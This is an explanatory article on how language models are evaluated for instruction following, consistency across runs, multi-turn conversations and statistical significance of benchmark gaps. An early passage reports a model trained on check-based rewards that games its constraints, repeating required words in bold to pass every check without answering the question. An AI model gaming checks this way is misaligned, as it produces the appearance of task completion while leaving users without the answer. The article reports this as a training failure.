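IFEval was easy to train for because it has only 25 types of instruction. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. The paper introduces a harder test, IFBench, with 58 new types of constraint and 300 prompts based on real chatbot requests. One constraint requires the answer to contain two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%, so their high IFEval scores partly reflected familiarity with its constraints.

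Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models with rewards for passing such checks. One small model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. But the training also taught the model to put the constraints ahead of the task, and its score on AlpacaEval, where a model judge assesses the whole answer, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

In an extreme case, the prompt described a flower shop's sales and asked what price cut would maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, four keywords and five uses of the word "interview". The trained model just repeated the required words in bold. If the output goes on for 972 words, it passes every check without giving the answer, which is a price cut of 19.6 yuan for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. When the researchers added a reward for overall quality, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but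 the IFBench score dropped back to 30.

Scores on IFBench don't follow general ability closely. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the test, listed Grok 4.20 at 82.9%, GPT-5.5 at 75.9% and three Claude models between 54.3% and 58.6%. Yet Claude Opus 4.7, one of the three, was only three points behind GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Ai2 cites Artificial Analysis' explanation that companies put more training into coding and tool use, which rarely improves instruction following. But these scores don't show that Claude is worse at following ordinary instructions, since Pyatkin and colleagues admit that some of IFBench's constraints may seem contrived. The Intelligence Index included IFBench for a time, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* doesn't list it among the ten tests in the September version.

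Giving more instructions at once also makes the test harder. In IFScale, a model has to write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words, such as "customer" and "logistics". According to *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, which introduced the test in 2025, the best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given all 500.

Newer models soon passed that limit. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included every word from a 500-word list, so Arize made the list longer. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half of them at 5,000. GPT-5.5's score dipped at 4,000 words, but it included 99% of them at 5,000.

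Including a particular word is about the easiest instruction to follow, and one word rarely conflicts with another. The score is the share of required words included, so a report missing 50 of 5,000 words still scores 99%, though it would fail if every instruction had to be met. That may be why Vasileva, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, reaches a less favorable conclusion from a test in which many constraints must be met together. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that it couldn't fit thousands of required words into a coherent report. Arize counted this as a failure, although many users would consider it a sensible reply.

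### Conversations and rubrics

Two tests go beyond what a program can check. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has 273 conversations of up to ten turns and grades only the model's last reply. One conversation tests whether the model keeps to an explicit instruction. The organiser of a children's film festival says at the start never to recommend films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films. Another tests whether the model recognises unstated intent. A user choosing a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her without mentioning the allergy again or telling the model to leave out nuts.

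Such replies are hard to grade. Model judges that read the whole conversation and applied general criteria agreed with human raters only 37% of the time. Agreement rose to 94% when the judges instead answered a yes-or-no question that a person had written for each conversation, such as whether any of the recipes contained nuts. The best model at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 41.4% of the test. The score is low partly because the researchers kept only conversations in which at least three of six leading models had failed.

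*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a test from Meta, uses longer rubrics. Experts wrote 1,645 prompts, each with up to 20 criteria on matters such as tone, format and length. Some prompts are single requests with at least six instructions. Others depend on earlier messages or on a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user writes to it. A model judge checks each criterion separately, and the answer passes only if it meets them all.

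This rule makes a small failure rate costly. If a model meets each criterion with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, its chance of meeting all *k* criteria is:

$$P(\text{all met}) = p^k$$

AdvancedIF prompts have close to eight criteria on average. A model that meets 97% of criteria would pass only 78% of prompts with eight criteria. GPT-5 scored 77.9%, so it may have met nearly all the individual criteria. The model did better on single requests (86.9%) than on prompts that depended on earlier messages (73.9%) or a system prompt (72.8%).

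The table gives the latest leading scores. The first and third rows come from running leaderboards, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* and Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge*.

| Test | Leading scores | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Grok 4.3 83.3%, Grok 4.20 82.9%, MiniMax-M3 82.9% | November 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| IFScale, 5,000 words | GPT-5.5 99% | May 2026 | Arize |
| MultiChallenge | Muse Spark 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.4%, GPT-5.4 Pro 69.2% | April 2026 | Scale Labs |
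| AdvancedIF | GPT-5 77.9%, Gemini 3 Pro 74.7% | November 2025 | He and colleagues |

Apart from the IFBench row, these results are older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Some are also hard to interpret. On MultiChallenge, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.0% without extended reasoning but 37.2% with the maximum amount. Scale Labs doesn't explain the drop, which could come from the harness. On AdvancedIF, more reasoning either improved each model's score or made little difference.

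### When the request leaves things out

Benchmark prompts usually contain more information than real requests. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) compared 718 developers' requests to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. It found that 88% of the real requests gave the problem and little else, compared with 7% of the benchmark statements. A developer might just say that the server crashes on empty input and needs fixing, while a benchmark item often adds how to reproduce the crash, the software versions involved and what should happen instead.

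Kim and colleagues took 381 of the benchmark tasks, cut each request down to what real users typically provide, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite it in a casual style. The code and the hidden tests stayed the same. Seven models then attempted both versions three times:

| Model | Detailed requests | Rank | Sparse requests | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 1 | 45.9% | 1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 2 | 43.5% | 3 |
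| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 3 | 41.6% | 4 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 4 | 44.0% | 2 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 5 | 40.7% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 6 | 36.7% | 6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 7 | 30.1% | 7 |

All seven models solved fewer tasks when the requests were sparse, by 6.4 percentage points on average. The spread among the four models originally ranked second to fifth grew from 1.7 to 3.3 points. One of them, MiMo V2.5 Pro, moved from fourth place to second, at well under half of Qwen3.7 Plus's cost per task. But the gap between the best and worst of the seven models narrowed from 19.8 to 15.8 points.

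The evidence for the change in ranking is weaker than the evidence for the drop in scores. Kim and colleagues report that MiMo V2.5 Pro gained a statistically significant 3.7 points relative to Qwen3.7 Plus. But their averages imply a gain of only 1.5 points, from 1.0 behind to 0.5 ahead, and a half-point lead is smaller than the variation between runs. The top model and the bottom two kept their places, which suggests that large differences between models persist when users write differently, but the order of nearly tied models may change. Someone choosing among nearly tied models should test them on requests like their own. Kim and colleagues tested none of the strongest models, so it is unknown whether those models' scores drop as much.

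### Would better prompts solve the problem?

One reply is that users should write better prompts, and RealSWE partly supports this. In further tests on four of the models, telling the model how the program should behave instead of how it currently did raised the share of bugs fixed by 8 points on average, which recovered most of the loss from sparse requests. For new features, explaining why the user wanted them helped by 3.4 points on average, though the effect varied between models. Reproduction steps, software versions and casual wording made no measurable difference to bug fixes.

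The reply is most convincing for a company that uses one prompt thousands of times, because it can test and revise that prompt. It is less convincing for individual users. Only about 5% of the real requests included the kind of information that helped most, and some users don't know exactly what they want until they see a result. The swimming teacher could have added "keep the time of the briefing" and "don't mention accidents", but would probably have thought of these only after reading the bad paragraph.

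Longer prompts can also be harder to follow because their instructions conflict. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on instructions for AI agents that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and found that models rarely followed the very long ones perfectly. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, attribute much of the decline in performance as instructions are added to conflicts between them, such as when a prompt demands both a thorough answer and a short one. Adding a correction step after the model had answered raised the share of instructions followed by up to 7 percentage points for prompts with two instructions, but only up to 4 for those with ten. Arize's results suggest that newer models probably cope better with length, but a list of keywords contains few conflicts, so Arize's test barely tests how models handle them.

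Benchmarks should also include poor prompts, even when better ones are available. If one model needs three extra sentences in its prompt to do what another does without them, the second is more useful to most people. A benchmark that always supplies those sentences can't show this difference.

### Intent has no answer key

Grading a model on unstated intent, unlike checking a word limit, requires someone to decide what the user meant. Almost everyone would agree about the nut allergy conversation, but many requests are less clear, and benchmark authors tend to remove them. He and colleagues told their experts to avoid prompts with ambiguous intentions. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) describes a revision of 54 of the 273 conversations, partly to remove cases in which several different replies could reasonably count as correct. Removing ambiguous requests makes the grading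 more reliable, but those are the requests that a model is most likely to misread. Users have complained that GPT-6.2 Astra misreads their intent, and a high score on any of these tests would not prove them wrong.

RealSWE keeps such requests but grades them with tests written for the detailed versions. If a user says only that a function crashes on empty input, a model could reasonably make it return an empty list or show a clear error message. The hidden tests may accept only one of these. Some of the 6.4-point drop may therefore come from sensible patches that differ from what the project's developers wanted. A real user might be equally dissatisfied with such a patch, but could explain the problem and ask again. RealSWE doesn't allow a second message. (In practice, a second message may not be enough, because models can lose accuracy when a task arrives in pieces.)

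Test designers could make the test fairer by asking several people who know the field what result they would want from each request. If they agreed, the grader could require that result. If they disagreed, the grader could give credit for a short question to the user, or for a choice that the model states openly and the user can easily reverse. Kim and colleagues suggest that coding tools should ask users for missing information before starting work. A benchmark with one message and one final answer doesn't reward a model for asking.

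### Unrequested changes

Limits on scope should be easier to test, because a program can compare a document before and after an edit. But none of the four harder tests has a separate score for leaving the rest of a document unchanged. The closest is a group of 41 MultiChallenge conversations in which the user revises a document several times and may return to an earlier version. In one, the user asks for a new change to a schedule, starting from the version before a workshop's finishing time was changed. The model has to find that version, copy it accurately and make only the new change. This group of conversations was the hardest part of the benchmark in Gupta and Siegel's March 2026 results, with a best score of 57.5% and an average of about 38.5%. A model can also fail by choosing the wrong version, so the scores don't show how often models made changes the user didn't ask for.

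Other tests hardly penalise a model for doing more than it was asked. In one IFEval prompt, the user requests a funny name for a new time zone. Zhou and colleagues present a sample answer as following the prompt's checkable instructions, although the model gives five names. On SWE-bench, a patch only has to pass the hidden tests, so a model can also rename variables or add a feature without lowering its score. FrontierCode 2.0 should be stricter, since a project's maintainers may refuse a patch that does more than they asked for.

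Counting changes outside the requested area would find many of these cases, but it would also penalise some necessary changes, since fixing a bug in one file may require an edit in another. Even "change nothing else" can leave room for judgement. If the third paragraph of the swimming teacher's email gave the wrong date for the first class, the best response would be to leave the date alone and point out the mistake. A program that compares the two versions could confirm that the date was unchanged, but only a grader who knew about the error could give credit for the warning.

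## Will the model give the same quality of answer every time?

Suppose an online shop accepts returns within 30 days and lets a chatbot decide on each request. A customer asks to return headphones bought 20 days ago, and the chatbot approves. The next day, another customer asks to return the same model, also bought 20 days earlier, and the chatbot refuses. A benchmark that asked only once would have recorded a success or a failure, depending on which answer it got.

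Consistency can fail in several ways, and a model may do well on one kind and badly on another:

| Kind of consistency | What changes | Example of a failure | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across repeated runs | Nothing | The chatbot approves a return today and refuses it tomorrow | Run the same item several times |
| Across rewordings and formats | Wording or layout | It approves "Can I return these?" but refuses "I'd like to send these back" | Ask in several ways |
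| Across the turns of a conversation | The order in which facts arrive | It refuses when the purchase date comes in the third message | Split one request into several messages |
| Between linked answers | The question | It gives 14 June as the deadline, then says 10 June is too late | Ask related questions and compare |
| Across silent updates | The model or servers behind an unchanged name | It approves in March what it refuses in April | Rerun the same items at intervals |

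Contradictions between linked answers are useful because testers can find them without an answer key. If one answer is that the deadline is 14 June and another is that 10 June is too late, at least one of them is wrong.

A model can also be consistently wrong, like a chatbot that refuses every valid return. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps, on multi-stage analytical work. On one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the failures tended to recur.

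### Scoring repeated attempts

If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, two measures describe what happens over *k* attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Testers calculate both for each task and then average each across tasks.

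Two models can both average 80% on ten tasks in different ways. Model A might always solve the same eight and never the other two, while Model B solves each task 80% of the time.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass^4 | 80% | 41% |
| pass@4 | 80% | 99.8% |

The two measures rank the models in opposite orders. The shop should prefer A, because it can find out which requests A gets wrong and send those to its staff. A programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works should prefer B.

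In practice, nobody knows *p*. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the paper that introduced pass^k, give unbiased estimates for a task that a tester has run *n* times with *c* successes:

$$\text{pass}^k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The first estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. For example, if four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, but this shortcut overstates pass^k on average.

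Real models fall between A and B. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran each model eight times on auditing tasks. Its pass^8 and pass@8 figures imply this division of the tasks:

| Model | Average success | Right all 8 times | Mixed | Wrong all 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% | 46% | 36% |
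| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 63% | 24% |

If Opus 5.5 had a 69% chance of solving each task, it would solve only about 5% of them on all eight attempts, so much of its average comes from tasks it solves reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have the same average, but Sol is better when every attempt has to succeed, and Astra is better when one success is enough.

Astra is more consistent at some kinds of work than others. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of software engineering in unfamiliar codebases, it fully solved 15 tasks on all five runs, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus had a slightly higher average and solved more tasks at least once (47, compared with 36 for Astra). A buyer therefore can't assume that the more consistent model on one benchmark will also be more consistent at other work.

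A stable overall score doesn't show that the individual results are stable either. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on business software, and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed exactly 480 of 555 tasks in two successive rounds. But 30 tasks had changed result, with as many new failures as new successes. The model passed 85.5% of tasks on average and 78.2% in all three rounds. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score of any model and the least steady results on individual tasks. (Run-to-run variation still adds some noise to a published score.)

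### τ-bench, then and now

Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench around customer service, where a company needs the same result every time. The agent can look up and change records in a shop's or airline's database, and has to follow a written policy. A second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the policy allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent should return the bottle and tell her both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

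A program compares the final database with the one correct result and checks that the agent's messages contain the required information. The conversation can go differently each time, so repeated runs show whether the agent copes with small differences in what the customer says. The program can miss mistakes by the agent, such as processing the return without first asking the customer to confirm.

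In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks, which is the chance of succeeding on the same task in all eight attempts, was about 25%.

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in the benchmark's older domains on a single attempt. In March 2026, it released a harder test, τ-Knowledge, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules in a large collection of company documents. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts. Giving the agent the right documents raised single-attempt success to only about 40%, so finding them was only part of the difficulty. By May, the best single-attempt result had risen to 37.4%, according to Barres (2026), one of the researchers behind the test. These figures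 predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### Has consistency kept up with accuracy?

The broadest study of this question is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. (Earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24 airline tasks.) Each model attempted every task five times. For each task, the researchers took the share of successful runs, *p̂*, and calculated:

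$$\text{outcome consistency} = (2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

A model that succeeds on all five attempts, or fails on all five, scores 1 for consistency. A four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. The overall reliability score combines consistency measures like this one with robustness (whether performance holds up under rewording and technical faults) and predictability (whether the model's confidence matches its results).

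Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose steadily. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online results page, support a milder version of this conclusion. The least accurate agent succeeded 16.7% of the time and scored 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate succeeded 80.0% of the time and scored 0.85. The most accurate agent's failure rate was about three quarters lower, and its reliability score was about half as far from perfect. Reliability does lag behind accuracy, but the improvement looks smaller than it is because even the least accurate agent scores 0.69.

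The four most accurate agents also had the highest outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87. The least accurate agent came next, at 0.80, because under the formula an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues found smaller models to be at least as consistent as larger ones.

An earlier version of the study gave much lower figures for outcome consistency, which *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, summarised as 30% to 75%. A mistake in the formula had given a score of zero to every task without a unanimous result, so the old figures are best read as the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

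Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency needs separate measurement because current models are far from perfectly accurate. They accept that a model that is always right is also always consistent. But in their view, an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a separate concern.

Newer results suggest that the objection already holds for some tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave models 467 tasks that require a series of dependent requests to other software, and ran each task five times. Every model solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once. The leading models' pass^5 was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rate, while GPT-5.4 mini's was 26.3 points below. On these tasks, better models were more consistent, and the ranking mostly reflected how reliably each model solved tasks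 that all of them could solve.

The best models are much less consistent on harder work. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests programming inside a game engine, Claude Fable 5 solved 80.4% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 48.8% on all five. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests business workflows, Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 17.6% every time. Claude Opus 5 was more consistent, solving 79.1% at least once and 47.5% every time.

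### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It calculates a score *z* for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is:

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

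A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1, and at a setting of zero the software picks that token. Even at zero, most commercial services don't always produce the same text from the same prompt, although in principle they should.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

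A server processes requests from several users in a batch. To use the chips efficiently, the software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches. The rounding in one person's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Usually this makes no difference, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher, and all the text that follows may then differ.

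The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical. This also rules out a popular explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the best version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same cause and describes a similar fix for another program that runs language models.

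A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. If model B gave one fixed answer to each task, it would solve about eight of the ten tasks every time and fail the rest every time, as model A does. Its pass^4 would rise from 41% to about 80%, but its average would stay the same. A customer who phrased the request differently could still get a different decision.

Answers can also change when a company changes its equipment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips affect a model's answers, especially in reasoning models, where a small early difference can change the reasoning that follows. A company may also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and the old score then describes a model that customers no longer get. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating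 tests at regular intervals. The shop could keep 50 past requests with agreed outcomes and rerun them every month.

### Does the wording still matter?

Early studies found that trivial changes to a prompt could greatly change a model's accuracy. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the formatting, such as spacing and capital letters, of prompts that included a few solved examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B changed by up to 76 percentage points. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so a benchmark with a single fixed format could favour some models by accident. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested rewordings on a larger scale, with 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test cases. According to the summary of their results in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), rewording the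 instructions changed the models' ranking as well as their scores.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 prompt templates. They found that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording came from rigid grading that counted correct answers as wrong when they were worded unexpectedly. They conclude that modern models are steadier than earlier studies suggested.

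Rewording still affects small models on multiple-choice questions, where the phrasing of the answer should matter less. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with about 7 billion parameters scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on reworded questions from ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI.

For stronger models, the best evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways. The four most accurate agents on Princeton's tracker were 84% to 90% as accurate on the reworded tasks as on the originals. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, where a request leads to one of a few possible actions, but several lost much more on GAIA, where an agent that reads the task slightly differently may run a different web search.

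These losses may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers capped the ratio at 1, so a chance drop in accuracy lowers the score but a chance rise can't lift it above 1. Some of GPT-4o's rewordings may also have changed the meaning of a task. In *RealSWE*, casual wording alone had no measurable effect on bug fixes. Current models seem far less sensitive to wording than those of 2023, but a tester who uses only one version of each prompt can't tell how much the wording affected the result.

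### When the request arrives in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested how this affects models' answers by splitting 600 benchmark tasks into pieces. In one school math problem, a boy who wants 60 snowballs makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the production rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will give 3 hours instead of the correct 5.

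The study tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the task per message. The researchers ran each task ten times in each format, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. On tasks with a right answer, a correct reply at any point counted as a success, so a model could try more than once.

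Models performed 39% worse on average when a task was split across several messages in a conversation than when they got the full task at once. Information lost in splitting the tasks can't explain the drop, because models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original performance. Even splitting a task into two messages lowered the performance of the two models tested that way.

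To separate ability from reliability, Laban and Hayashi compared good and bad runs of the same task. They called the 90th-percentile score "aptitude" and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles "unreliability". In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. They conclude that models mostly keep their ability but use it less dependably. On a pass-or-fail task, however, about two successes in ten runs are enough for a full aptitude score, so aptitude can stay the same even when a model's chance of success drops sharply.

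Models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their earlier answers. Lowering the temperature hardly helped in conversations. For GPT-4o, a temperature of zero cut unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the whole task came in one message, but left it at around 30 points in conversation, where one different word early on can change everything that follows.

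Repeating the user's information helped more. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0% when it received the full instruction in one message and 59.1% when the instruction was spread over a conversation. A final message restating everything raised the conversation score to 76.6%. A user whose conversation has gone wrong will therefore probably do better starting a new one with all the requirements in the first message.

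Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models get lost because they misunderstand what the user wants, rather than because they lack ability. This is largely compatible with Laban and Hayashi's account, since a model that answers too early has also misjudged what the user wants at that point.

Further training can remove most of the problem, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to a request split across several messages as they would to the same request in one message. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. The researchers wrote in May 2026 that even leading models still did worse in conversation, but none of these studies measured the gap for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

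### When variation helps

Some users want a different answer each time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a writing assistant would be terrible at its job if it produced the same story every time. But answers can vary between runs and still repeat the same idea, as when the models repeatedly compared time to a river. A test for a brainstorming tool should count the different useful ideas, because a low consistency score may reflect only changes in wording.

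Variation also helps when someone can recognise a correct answer. A programmer can run software tests on four patches and keep one that passes, and a mathematician can run four proofs through a proof checker. With a perfect check, four attempts raise model B's success rate from 80% to 99.8%, at four times the cost. Without a check, choosing one of the four at random still gives a success rate of 80%.

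An imperfect check gives a smaller gain. Suppose B makes two attempts and a model judge picks between them. Both attempts are right 64% of the time, and exactly one is right 32% of the time. *LitBench* found that its best off-the-shelf judge agreed with readers 73% of the time. If the judge picks the right answer in 73% of the cases where only one is right, B's success rate is about 87%, compared with 96% for a perfect judge. For questions with a single short answer, taking the majority of three attempts would raise B to about 90% without a judge. None of these methods helps A, which gives the same wrong answers every time.

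All of them also require that the attempts do no harm before someone chooses among them. A programmer can throw away three bad patches, but if the shop's chatbot sends a refund to the wrong account, a correct second attempt doesn't bring the money back. For an agent that acts without review, pass^k is the more relevant measure, with *k* set to the number of consecutive times the shop needs it to be right.

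## Does a lead of one or two points mean anything?

In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59. Anyone who prefers Gemini for this reason assumes that the gap is real, meaning that it isn't due to luck and would reappear on other items of the same kind. They also assume that it is large enough to affect their work. Either assumption can be wrong even if the other is right.

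### How much of a score is luck?

Suppose model A gets 410 of 500 test items right (82%) and model B gets 400 (80%). A different 500 items on the same subject would have given both models slightly different scores. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) therefore treats the items as a random sample from all the items that could have been on the test. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error that this sampling causes in a score.

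A single item scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Its distance from the average is 1 − *p* when the answer is right and *p* when it is wrong, so its variance (the average squared distance) is:

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Averaging *n* independent items divides the variance by *n*. The standard error is the square root of the result:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives a standard error of 1.7 points for A and 1.8 for B. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so A's runs from 78.6% to 85.4% and B's from 76.5% to 83.5%.

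Many coding tests are much smaller. DeepSWE v1.1 has only 113 tasks, according to the software company Vellum. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 74.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 72.7%, a gap of fewer than two tasks. If Astra attempted each task once, the standard error of its score is about 4 points.

### Comparing two models item by item

If A and B had taken separate tests, their chance errors would be independent, and the variances would add up:

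$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

The 2-point gap is smaller than this. But A and B took the same test, so they shared some of their luck. A batch of unusually hard items lowers both scores and hardly changes the gap. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the models on each item:

| | B right | B wrong |
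|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 385 | 25 |
| **A wrong** | 15 | 75 |

The difference is +1 on the 25 items that only A got right, −1 on the 15 that only B got right, and 0 on the other 460. Its average is 0.02 and its average square is 40/500 = 0.08, so its variance is 0.08 − 0.02² = 0.0796. The standard error of the gap is then:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0796}{500}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

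Pairing halves the standard error, but the 95% interval, from −0.5 to 4.5 points, still includes zero, so the lead could be due to chance. The models disagreed on 40 items, which split 25 to 15. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about 15% of the time.

This doesn't show that A and B are equally good, since the interval also includes a 4-point lead for A. The test is simply too small to decide. To find out how many items would be enough, Miller uses a standard formula, which for one answer per item is:

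$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, v}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the gap to detect and *v* is the variance of the difference. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, meaning the chance of detecting the gap if it exists, at 80%. For A and B, the formula gives about 1,560 items. An unpaired comparison would need about 6,000. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a one-point lead takes about four times as many items as detecting a two-point lead. In Miller's own example, detecting a 3-point gap requires 969 items, and he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

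The number of questions on a test can matter more than the size of the gap between scores. Miller compares two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics problems, but trails by 3.1 points on 164 coding problems and by 2.7 on a multilingual test. Only the mathematics gap, the smallest of the three, is statistically significant.

Readers of a release table usually can't make a paired comparison, because the table gives only averages. They also can't rely on whether two models' separate intervals overlap, because those intervals don't account for both models answering the same questions. Testers who have the item-by-item results can do the calculations with free software such as *evalci* (2026). Only 16% of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

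### Related items and repeated runs

The formulas assume the items are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which repeats 250 school mathematics problems in several languages.

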